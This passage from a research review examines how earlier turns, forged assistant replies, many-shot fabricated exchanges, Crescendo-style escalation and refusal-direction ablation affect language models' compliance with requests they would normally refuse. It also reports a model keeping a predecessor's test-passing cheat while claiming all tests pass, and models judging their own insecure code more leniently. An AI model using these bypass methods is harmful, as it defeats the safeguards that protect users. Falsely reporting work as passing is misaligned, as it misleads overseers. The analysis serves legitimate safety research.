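| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

A real refusal of an unrelated request significantly lowered compliance on five models, by 12 to 31 points, so the effect of an earlier no in 3R-Bench isn't limited to forged text or security questions. But the same kind of refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that having declined something extreme may make a modest request look reasonable to these models.

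Having already answered one harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, about as much as two forged refusals did in 3R-Bench. This weakens the idea that an unrelated acceptance makes a model more willing. Perhaps a factual answer sets a sober tone that makes a bare opinion about the worst airline seem out of place. But on a second set of requests, which each model had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, a harmless answered question made no difference or raised compliance slightly, while an unrelated refusal still lowered it for every model with at least 20 such requests.

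The last column shows that the effect of a refusal also depends on what it covered. Four Claude models were more willing to give one opinion after refusing to rank a whole industry and insult anyone who disagreed. Both Claude models in 3R-Bench complied less after refusals, but there the forged refusal covered exactly the request that the user then repeated. Jordan interprets this pattern as a model keeping to what its own refusal asserted, which may not cover a smaller request but does cover an identical one.

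Repeating the same requests also adds little precision, according to Jordan's figures. On Opus 5, going from one answer per condition to ten narrows the margin of error for 60 requests from 12.9 to 8.6 points. Going from 10 requests to 60, with ten answers each, narrows it from 19.4 to 8.7. A precedent experiment would therefore learn more from adding requests than from collecting more answers per request.

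### A yes to something close to the limit

The large gains in compliance from an earlier yes come from studies in which the model first grants a request similar to the one it would refuse. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models for instructions to make regulated drugs, choosing substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. Average compliance was 47 per cent for direct requests and 83 per cent when an easier request of the same kind and a full answer to it came first.

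Jordan tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. After a single earlier acceptance, their compliance rose by 36 points on average in one study and fell by between 10 and 35 points in the other. The contrast suggests that an earlier yes sets a precedent for a doubtful request only if it was given to another doubtful request. The earlier answer may also help because instructions for one substance may contain chemistry that applies to another. Jordan describes the earlier acceptance as scripted, so the model probably had not written it. The comparison also adds the user's earlier request along with the reply, so it doesn't show what effect that request would have had alone.

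Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two kinds of yes more directly, on four open models. They filled the conversation with many earlier exchanges, some in which the assistant had answered harmless requests and some in which it had answered harmful ones, and then posed a harmful request. In all four models, the two kinds of acceptance had different effects. To measure what the harmless ones add, they kept the number of harmful acceptances fixed and fitted

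logit P(comply) = β₀ + β₁ log(*N*_harmful + 1) + β₂ log(*N*_harmless + 1),

where the *N* terms count the exchanges of each kind and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A negative β₂ means that harmless acceptances make the model less likely to comply. It was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, so each doubling of the harmless exchanges cut the odds of compliance by about 12 or 13 per cent. For OLMo-3.1-32B it was indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-OSS-20B it was +0.03, which raises the odds by about 2 per cent per doubling.

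These histories are longer than any in the escalation studies, and the harmless exchanges always came first, furthest from the final request. Dai and Patel found that the models gave more weight to recent exchanges, so this order would understate the effect of the harmless ones. Still, the result agrees with Jordan's. Crescendo's early steps are harmless by design, and on this evidence, complying with them doesn't in itself make the model more likely to comply later. If the early steps help the attack, they probably do so through the content they add to the conversation.

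### A near-null result on invented answers

According to one self-published experiment, earlier cooperation very probably has no effect on a related failure, in which a model makes up an answer to a question that has none. Eight models, most of them from 2024, received questions about invented places and a system prompt that forbade them to refuse. They avoided inventing an answer 53.7 per cent of the time without any earlier exchange, and 54.3 per cent of the time after correctly answering three factual questions.

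The data can't support that conclusion. With 637 answers in each condition, treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +6 points, which includes the 5.75-point gain that Yang and colleagues found after acceptances. The author also claims that the test would have detected a true effect of 5 points about four times in five, but at the strict significance level used, the chance was below one in ten.

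The design also makes an effect hard to detect. Both conditions included the instruction never to refuse, which had already cut resistance from 87.6 to 53.7 per cent, so any effect of the three earlier answers had to appear in addition to that drop. No condition included the three answers without the instruction. The earlier answers were also honest responses to answerable questions, so they set no precedent for inventing an answer.

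Two other conditions in the same experiment contradict the null. When the three earlier questions were about real geography, resistance to questions about invented places rose to 72.2 per cent. When real medical questions came before one about an invented drug, resistance fell from 70.5 to 42.2 per cent, though in that test the automatic scorer and the model acting as judge agreed hardly better than chance. The earlier answers evidently could change the next one, in a direction that depended on their content.

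Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, ran a similar test without instructing the model to answer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, a search tool and asked it the same final question after conversations of different lengths, from one to nine turns in total. As conversations grew longer, the model became worse at admitting that the final question had no answer if the earlier questions were all answerable, but held steady or improved slightly if they were all unanswerable. Carrying earlier decisions to answer or abstain into the next turn would produce this pattern. But the questions and search results changed along with those decisions, so the model may have been responding to the kind of question it kept receiving.

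## Does it matter whether the model really wrote its earlier answers?

Yang and colleagues forged the earlier replies in 3R-Bench. Jordan had the models write their own refusals, and Crescendo also relies on replies that the target model wrote itself. If a forged reply affects a model differently from a real one, results from forged histories may not apply to a live escalation. A simple argument suggests that authorship cannot matter in itself, and it also shows where a difference could come from.

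### The same tokens give the same probabilities

A chat model computes the probabilities for its next token from the tokens already in its input. While it writes a reply, it computes activations at each position, and the software draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. The draw affects later computation only through the chosen token. When a developer later sends the conversation back, the model therefore computes the same activations again, apart from tiny rounding differences. Some services store the activations to avoid recomputing them, but the stored values are the same ones the tokens would produce.

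If someone copies the model's real reply word for word and submits it under the assistant's label, the probabilities of the next answer don't change, because P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*) contains no term for who wrote *a*.

Real and forged replies can still differ on average, because they are usually different texts. For a conversation with one earlier exchange, the two compliance rates are

real: Σₐ *p*(*a* | *u*) P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*)

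forged: Σₐ *f*(*a*) P(comply | *u*, *a*, *q*),

where *p* gives the probability of each reply that the model might write and *f* the probability of each reply that the forger might supply. Suppose the bookshop assistant, asked where the suspects were, answers vaguely nine times in ten and gives full alibis once in ten. Suppose also that it later names the thief 20 per cent of the time after a vague answer and 70 per cent after full alibis. Real conversations then give away the ending 25 per cent of the time on average, and a forger who always supplies full alibis gets it 70 per cent of the time. The 45-point gap comes entirely from which replies appear in the history. Crescendo's deletions shift the mix in a similar way.

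Forged text can also sound different from the model's own. More generally, it can be text that the model was unlikely to write, which is measurable on open models as the average surprise per token,

*s*(*a*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *T* is the reply's length in tokens. An unfamiliar style raises *s*, and so does an acceptance of something the model nearly always refuses. The model computes its predictions at every position as it rereads the conversation, so the mismatch between what it would have written and what stands there can influence later tokens.

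Hidden reasoning is a third difference. If a service passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the input for a real conversation includes that reasoning, while a forged reply usually comes without any. Two conversations with the same visible replies then contain different tokens, though the argument still holds for the full input. The missing reasoning might have helped the attacker, for instance by recording why the request seemed acceptable, or hindered them by recording a doubt.

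### Histories that the client supplies

An attacker can forge a model's reply without access to the model's internals. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (March 2025), Russinovich and Salem pointed out that many AI systems rely on the client (the user's or developer's software) to resend the conversation, and trust whatever history it sends. With an open model, the user controls the whole input.

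The two researchers tried forged histories on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, across 11 kinds of prohibited content. Nearly all the models produced some of this content, but Llama 2 resisted throughout. The models date from early 2025 or before. A task counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. The paper gives no success rate for the same requests without the forged history, so it shows that the method works but not how much the forged reply contributes. In 3R-Bench, which had that baseline, forged acceptances raised compliance only slightly.

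*Response Attack* (Ziqi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on eight models, an earlier reply planted in the dialogue could steer the next one towards prohibited content. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found prefilling to be a widespread vulnerability, although not every provider allows it.

### Hundreds of fabricated exchanges

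The best-known study of fabricated turns, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), is now dated. The researchers filled the context of several 2023 models with invented exchanges in which an assistant granted harmful requests, then added a new harmful request. They had to use the developer API because chat services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented dialogue. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

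They found that the effect followed a power law,

−E[log P(harmful reply | *n* exchanges)] = *C* *n*^(−α) + *K*.

The left side measures how unlikely the harmful reply is, averaged over requests, and it shrinks towards the constant *K* as *n* grows. With invented values of 8 for *C*, 0.5 for α and 0 for *K*, the probability of that reply is about 0.03 per cent after one exchange, 14 per cent after 16 and 61 per cent after 256. An attack that almost always fails with a few exchanges can therefore succeed with many.

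Anil and colleagues also changed the role labels. In one version they swapped them, putting the compliant answers under the user's label and the questions under the assistant's. In another they replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer". The test questions were harmless, but the fabricated exchanges led the model to answer them with insults. The new labels changed the starting level (*C*) but left the rate at which the attack improved with more exchanges (α) much the same. Changing *C* alone is equivalent to multiplying the number of exchanges by a fixed factor, so the labels affected how many exchanges the attack needed.

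The changes even seemed to make the attack stronger, which the researchers suggest may be because safety training had not covered such odd formats. The swapped labels attribute the assistant's answers to the user, so if the attack had depended on the model taking those answers as its own, the swap should have weakened it. But Ye and colleagues found that newer models judge roles largely by style, so a model might treat an assistant-like answer as its own even under the wrong label.

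In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input, better explains most of the effect. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on ordinary tasks such as logic puzzles and trivia, where prior compliance isn't a factor. The attack failed when all the examples came from one narrow topic unrelated to the final request, but examples from many other topics worked about as well as examples on the same topic as the request.

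Later results on small open models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding examples on models of similar size, perhaps because small models make poorer use of long inputs. Neither result shows how the effect scales on the large models in use today.

Copying a pattern in this way probably contributes little to a short escalation. Crescendo worked on models of the same generation within ten rounds, most of them harmless, whereas five openly harmful exchanges were not enough for the many-shot attack. The two studies used different models and requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the success of a short escalation depends more on the content of its exchanges and the wording of the final request than on how many times the assistant has complied.

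### Can a model tell which words are its own?

A forged reply could be less effective than a real one if the model recognises that it didn't write it. Anthropic tested this with single words in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). The researchers showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". On the next turn, they asked the models whether they had meant to say it. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

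The researchers then repeated the conversation but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations at positions before the forced word. The model then tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern afterwards, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the clearest change.

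In this experiment, the answer changes while the tokens stay the same, but only because the experimenters altered the activations. In ordinary use, the tokens determine the activations before a reply, whoever wrote the reply. The researchers reason that a model can tell its own words from planted ones only by estimating how likely it was to produce them. If so, the model should fail to notice a planted answer that it was likely to give, and it might conclude that someone else wrote an improbable word that it did produce.

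Wang and colleagues extended the test to longer text. A model might reject harmful text because it is harmful, without noticing that someone else wrote it, so they wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options as the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or a complete earlier reply.

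They scored two outcomes. Detection means the model, when asked, says the inserted text was not its own. Resistance means its final answer does not follow the inserted text. Only four of the eight models detected insertions better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged untouched text.

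The published breakdown rules out the other two positions, so the lowest detection rate is apparently for a complete earlier reply, the kind of forgery 3R-Bench uses. Opus 4.5 therefore noticed about one such reply in eleven. Yet it returned to its usual preference in about a third of cases, nearly always without saying that the reply wasn't its own. Across all the models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

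Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it no more consistently. In every model, the odds of resistance differed by a factor of 6.5 to 32 depending on whether the text argued for or against the model's usual preference.

A forged acceptance of a doubtful request also goes against what the model usually does, so some models may reverse it without recognizing the forgery. This would make forged acceptances weaker than the real replies in a Crescendo conversation, and may be one reason they raised compliance so little in 3R-Bench. But the evidence comes from preferences about things such as games, and a preference that is harmless to reverse may behave differently from a safety rule.

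### Detection depends on how the researchers ask

Opus 4.5's detection rate on inserted reasoning rose from about 35 to 95 per cent under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried. Warning models in advance also increased detection but produced more false alarms. Without a prompt, models almost never mentioned tampering. In a separate test on 14 models, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked about tampering, rating the replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one in about four of five random pairs. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement.

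All 14 models received the same conversations, so they can't all have written the original turns. The test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong with the rest, which a careful human reader might also be able to do. It is weaker evidence of whether a model can recognise its own writing.

The results were more dramatic for harmful transcripts, where Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of earlier turns that showed an assistant seriously misbehaving. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved that way, so they could not check whether it would disown its own misconduct just as often. It might disown these turns because the behaviour is out of character rather than because it detects a forgery.

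Coding transcripts suggest a real risk that models will deny writing their own work. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work, along with nearly everything else. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one set of transcripts, the test software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict on authorship. Removing the tags changed the results considerably. Anyone forging a history for an experiment could unknowingly introduce a similar flaw, and might then mistake a reaction to the formatting for a reaction to authorship.

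### Judging the same action under two labels

A model that recognizes its own writing could act differently even if it never reports recognizing it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found such an effect when models judge their own actions. They asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions, such as forwarding confidential documents, for correctness or risk. In one version, the action appeared in a user's message. In the other, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, or the model produced and rated it in the same turn.

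The models were more lenient when the action appeared on the assistant's side, particularly when it was bad. When the user presented a code patch, models scored a working patch above a faulty one in 99 per cent of random pairs. The figure fell to 92 per cent when the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was labelled as the assistant's. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

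The leniency was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. In the earlier-turn condition, the researchers recorded the model's output and pasted it back as assistant text. The bias survived this copying, as the argument about identical tokens predicts. The difference between the model's own actions and the others must therefore have been in the text, most likely because the model assigned high probability to its own wording and choices. Actions from other sources also contain different mistakes, which may be easier for the model to spot, but the comparison with the user-message version should remove much of that difference.

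These results make authorship look more important than the swapped labels in the many-shot study did. But they come from a different task, in which the models rated an action after the fact and weren't asked for anything they would normally refuse. A model that overlooks the risk in its own earlier reply might also miss how far a conversation has drifted, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Taking over after another model cheated

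Earlier replies can come from a different model even when nobody is attacking, because software may switch to a cheaper model partway through a session. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a new model takes over after the earlier one has misbehaved, for example by cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The new model had to check the work, repair it, inform the team and make no false claims.

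Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 81 per cent of these takeovers, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. The gap varied widely between models, with Gemini 4 Argon passing 98 per cent of takeovers and Claude Opus 5.5 passing 64 per cent. The five models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the model pointed out that the cheat was wrong but kept it. In one case, an earlier model had added a line giving a deliberately wrong result so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, left the line in place and reported that all tests passed.

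In a small follow-up, the researchers showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. Tampered test files then survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, so the models had apparently just not noticed them. Code written specially to satisfy a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22, so the extra information helped much less with that kind of cheat.

A model will evidently continue a cheat even when it didn't write it. The 16-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of precedent, because repairing someone else's work is harder than doing honest work from the start. The cheat is also in the files, so it would remain even if the earlier messages were removed. The study didn't include sessions in which the model inherited its own cheat, so it can't show whether models correct someone else's misconduct more readily than their own.

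### Real and forged replies before the same request

None of these studies tests the same request after real and forged replies matched for content and length. Huang and colleagues came closest by comparing logged replies with each model's own, but they covered only everyday chat, and the replies differed in quality as well as authorship.

The experiment would start from a real conversation with fixed user messages, in which the model has granted a borderline request. The researchers would then put the final request, worded so that it makes sense alone, after several versions of the reply, always under the assistant's label:

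- the real reply, in the original conversation
- the same reply, pasted into a new conversation
- a rewrite by a different model, with the same facts and the same length
- a rewrite by the target model itself, with the same facts and the same length

The first two versions should give the same compliance rate. If they don't, something other than the visible text is affecting compliance, such as retained reasoning or a filter run by the service. The target model's own rewrite controls for rewriting, so a difference between the two rewrites would suggest that the source of the wording affects compliance. If the model complies equally often after both, compliance depends on the facts in the reply rather than on who wrote it.

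On open models, the researchers could also calculate *s*(*a*) for every version and check whether compliance rises as the surprise falls. If it does, and two equally probable replies work equally well whoever wrote them, then the model's own text is effective because it is familiar. They would also need to repeat the comparison with refusals, which may not behave like acceptances.

The comparison has to exclude requests that a model never grants, because there is no real acceptance to match against a forged one. Any forged acceptance of such a request is text that the model would hardly ever have written.

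## Why would earlier compliance make later compliance more likely?

Earlier compliance both raised and lowered GPT-5 mini's later compliance. When Meincke and colleagues began its conversation with an acceptance of a similar questionable request, the share of requests it did not refuse rose from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent. When Jordan had the same dated version of the model answer a harmless factual question first, its compliance with a later request fell by 34.5 percentage points. The two studies used different requests and counted compliance differently, but any explanation of why earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely should still allow for cases where it doesn't.

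The five explanations below can all be true at once, but they predict different results when an experimenter moves the earlier replies into the user's turn, hides them, replaces them with an acceptance of an unrelated request, or rewords the last request.

### Consistency with an earlier yes

The oldest explanation comes from social psychology. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked each woman to let a team of men spend two hours in her house listing every household product. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, against 22 per cent of those who heard only the second request. In another experiment, they asked householders to put up a big, clumsy road-safety sign in the front garden. Only 17 per cent agreed when there had been no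 earlier request, but 76 per cent did if they had already put up a small sign on the same subject. Nearly half agreed when the earlier favour was of a different kind and for a different cause.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. They often explain it by Daryl Bem's 1967 self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. A woman who puts up the small sign without any pressure concludes that she cares about road safety, so turning down the large sign would conflict with how she sees herself.

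The effect is modest. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments and found a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, that would mean 58.5 per cent agreement with the small request first and 41.5 per cent without it. They also found that the technique works only for causes that benefit other people. Self-perception may not be the only process involved. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identified six, including conformity and commitment, and argued that their combined effects explain the results.

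Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, applied the theory to language models. They argue that a harmful question creates a conflict between the model's aim of helping the user and its safety rules, and that a model that has already agreed to a harmless, related request resolves the conflict by staying consistent with what it did before. Their automated escalation succeeded in 83.9 per cent of cases on eight models from 2023, against about 5 per cent on average for direct requests. Those models are now of historical interest, and the comparison couldn't have tested the theory because the escalation changed the user's words, the number of attempts and the model's replies all at once. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), a later paper with a similar hypothesis, instead begins by having the model respond to something already slightly harmful.

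The analogy with people works best for that later version. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, compliance rose from 47 to 83 per cent after such an acceptance, a correlation of about .38, more than twice the human figure. Self-perception should also work in reverse, since someone who has said no may come to see herself as unwilling. The forged refusals that Yang and colleagues used did lower compliance across their eight models taken together.

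The analogy fails in other respects. Jailbreaks don't serve a prosocial cause. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, made the large request either immediately or two days later, and had either the same person or a different one make it. The foot-in-the-door technique raised agreement in every combination except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, people agreed less often than if they had heard only the large request. Escalation in a chat window matches this case because the same user makes the larger request without a delay. Harmless first requests, which Wang, Xie and colleagues recommend, lowered compliance in all nine models Jordan tested on the main set of requests.

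A person who agrees to something remembers it and may carry a changed self-image into the next day. A chat model has only the transcript, so a forged acceptance affects it the same way as a real one with the same wording. Meincke and colleagues offer a more modest explanation that doesn't require a self-image. Models learn from human writing, in which people often follow through on their commitments, and later training rewards polite and cooperative replies. A model could therefore reproduce consistent behaviour without having any underlying attitude.

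Self-perception theory in its strict form, unlike the other explanations, predicts that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely only if it was one's own and freely given. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect in people depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, which makes sense if people who receive a reward attribute their agreement to it. To test this in a model, an experimenter could put the same earlier acceptance in two conversations and add to one of them an instruction that the assistant had to answer everything up to that point. If consistency matters, the acceptance should have less effect on the next answer in the conversation with the instruction.

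### Continuing the pattern

A language model predicts text, and text tends to continue in the same pattern. If every request so far has received a helpful answer, the next request is followed by the same assistant marker that preceded those answers. The model therefore gives a higher probability to opening its reply as it opened the earlier ones, and an accepting opening makes a full answer more likely. On this view, the earlier exchanges act as in-context examples.

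Crescendo appeals to models' tendency to follow patterns, and the best evidence for that tendency comes from the many-shot experiments, which used hundreds of invented exchanges. Models also follow patterns of refusal. Jordan cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who cut the success rate of attacks by inserting invented refusals into the context.

The many-shot attack failed with five examples, while Meincke and colleagues raised compliance from 47 to 83 per cent with one. The two results are compatible because the requests had very different initial compliance rates. Meincke and colleagues' increase multiplied the odds of compliance by about 5.5, which would raise a compliance rate of 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. One example can therefore noticeably increase compliance with a borderline request but have almost no effect on a request that the model nearly always refuses.

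If the model were copying a pattern, compliance should depend on the number of earlier acceptances and how closely they resemble the new request. It should matter little whether the assistant gave them freely or which speaker they are labelled with, as long as the question-and-answer layout is kept. Harmless answers don't fit this explanation well. A pattern of "every request gets an answer" should make the next answer more likely, yet harmless answers lowered compliance in Jordan's main experiment and, on two of four models, in Dai and Patel's. A narrower pattern, such as "factual questions get factual answers", would explain why harmless answers don't raise compliance, but not so easily why they lower it.

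### What kind of assistant is speaking?

A language model first learns to continue text by many kinds of writers. Further training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful and careful assistant. Earlier replies in a conversation are evidence about which character is speaking, and a reply that a careful assistant would be unlikely to give suggests that the character is less careful.

Suppose the speaker is either careful or lax. After *n* earlier replies, the odds that it is lax are

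odds(lax | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ) = odds(lax) × ∏ᵢ [P(*a*ᵢ | lax) / P(*a*ᵢ | careful)].

In an example with invented numbers, the odds that the speaker is a lax assistant rather than a careful one start at 1 to 99. A lax assistant would grant a certain doubtful request 90 per cent of the time and a careful one 10 per cent, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by nine. The probability that the speaker is lax rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent after one acceptance, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. An answer to a harmless question leaves the odds unchanged if either assistant would give it, and lowers them if it is a little more typical of the careful one. The same formula therefore accounts for both of GPT-5 mini's results, which neither consistency nor a simple count of acceptances can explain. Nobody has shown that chat models carry out this calculation, but something close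 to it may follow from learning to predict what a given speaker will write next.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies in each role. They did the same for the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages,

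*v* = mean(normal Assistant) − mean(all roles),

and the position of a reply is how far its activations point along *v*.

A reply's position on the Assistant axis is related to safety. When the models were asked harmful questions without being assigned a role, they gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks that assigned a willing character raised the rate to between 65 and 89 per cent, and pushing the activations towards the Assistant end lowered it significantly. However, the axis doesn't measure harmfulness. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but only the demon was much more harmful.

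Lu and colleagues also let the models talk for up to 15 turns with another model that played the user. Replies stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or questioned the model about its own awareness. If this drift explains escalation, a reply that has moved away from the Assistant end should make the next reply more likely to move away too.

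The paper presents some evidence on this question but interprets it as favoring the opposite view. The researchers converted each of 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted two regressions. The embeddings predicted the position of the model's next reply well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10. The paper concludes that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message "rather than where it was before". If that is right, the user's words matter more than the character established by the model's earlier replies.

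These two regressions can't establish it, because neither uses the earlier position as a predictor. In a coding conversation, every message is about code and every reply lies near the Assistant end, so the message and the earlier position carry much of the same information. If replies seldom move far within a conversation, the earlier position alone would predict the next one very well. The missing comparison is a fit on the earlier position, first alone and then together with the message. Lu and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, that each user message depends on the conversation so far.

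In another experiment, a model answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. Its second reply was harmful more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant end, with correlations between .39 and .52. But the instruction to play the role was still in the conversation, and it could have caused both the first reply's distance from the Assistant end and the harmful second reply.

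One of the paper's case studies suggests how harmless requests might lower compliance. Qwen was playing a dishonest broker and granting every unethical request. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its replies returned to the normal Assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of its attempts. This is one conversation with one model, but it matches the direction of Jordan's result, since an ordinary helpful answer is what the careful character would write.

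An experimenter could separate the effects of character and pattern by using a reply that shows a lax character but grants nothing. For example, before the customer asks about any ending, the bookshop assistant might say that the rule about endings is silly and that it has never taken it seriously. If the assistant then names the thief more readily, a pattern of acceptances cannot be the cause.

### A last request with nothing in it to refuse

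The earlier reply may only give the user something to refer to, whereas all the explanations so far assume that it makes the model more willing. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests reacts to signs of harm, and the last message of an escalation may contain none. The customer can ask "Whom does that leave?" without mentioning a thief or an ending because the assistant has already written about the suspects.

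The Microsoft team that masked and relabelled Crescendo conversations favours a version of this explanation. The best evidence for it is Crescendo's request about swearing, which the model was likely to accept only when the user left the word out. If the explanation is right, moving the earlier replies into the user's turn should change nothing, provided the last request still refers to them. Earlier compliance with an unrelated request shouldn't help, because it gives the user nothing to refer to.

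The explanation can't account for the gain Meincke and colleagues found. Their last request named the regulated substance in the same words in both conditions, but it succeeded far more often after the earlier exchange. The explanation also doesn't specify what counts as a sign of harm, which could be a word on a sensitive subject or a request for something a person could use to do damage.

Jordan has evidence for the second reading. The study took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or scripts, that models had sometimes refused, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. None of the original requests came from the most harmful category, and Jordan notes that the study lacks a control that changes the wording but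 not the thing requested. But if sensitive words alone had caused the refusals, changing the kind of answer requested should not have removed nearly all of them.

In an earlier study, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, Du, Mo and colleagues (2025) emphasized words. They examined which parts of a conversation receive a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes at each step. They sent 100 five-turn escalations to Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and judged by hand that 22 succeeded and 78 failed. They averaged the attention that the tokens of the final reply gave to each earlier token across the model's 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, then summed the averages for each turn.

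The model attended strongly to the first and last requests and very little to the user's requests in between. Whether or not the attack succeeded, it attended more to its own replies than to those middle requests. Du and colleagues report that in successful attempts, attention shifted from the harmful words of the last request to the history, especially the model's earlier replies. They suggest that a model refuses when its attention to certain words passes a threshold, and that a long conversation dilutes this attention. In one example, a key word's share of attention fell from 11 per cent to 2 per cent when the same request came at the end of a conversation, and the model answered it.

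The researchers report a significance test only for the lower attention to the last request. The higher attention to the model's replies may not be a separate finding, because when the last request receives less attention, something else has to receive more. The total attention a turn receives also grows with its length. Refusals are usually short, so conversations in which the model refused earlier steps would show little attention to its replies for that reason alone.

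A more serious problem is that the researchers measured attention from the second token of the reply onwards, when the model may already have started to refuse or comply. A full answer builds on the earlier replies more than a stock refusal does, so the extra attention could be a result of complying.

Even a difference measured at the right moment would remain a correlation. Each attention head passes on a weighted sum,

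output = Σₖ αₖ *v*ₖ,

where αₖ is the attention weight on token *k* and *v*ₖ is the information that the head takes from it. A large weight on a token with a small *v*ₖ contributes little. After the first layers, a token's *v*ₖ may also contain information that other tokens have passed to it, so attention to a word in the last request can carry content from an earlier reply. Models often put a large weight on the very first tokens of their input whatever those tokens say, which may be why the first request scored so highly. To find out whether the replies matter, an experimenter has to change them or block them and see whether the answer changes. The attack that Du and colleagues built from their findings doesn't settle the question, because it alters both the user's turns and the model's replies.

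Their dilution account predicts that a long, harmless and unrelated conversation should weaken attention to harmful words about as much as an escalation does. But others have partly tested this. In the survey by Li and colleagues, repeating a request lengthened the conversation but barely raised success, and in Jordan's main experiment even one harmless exchange made models comply less often.

### A refusal signal concentrated in the opening words

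The remaining explanation concerns where in a reply a refusal takes place. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages,

*r* = mean(*h* | harmful request) − mean(*h* | harmless request),

gave them a refusal direction. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along *r*, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added *r*, the models refused harmless ones. Because the researchers changed the activations themselves, this is evidence of cause, which the attention study lacks.

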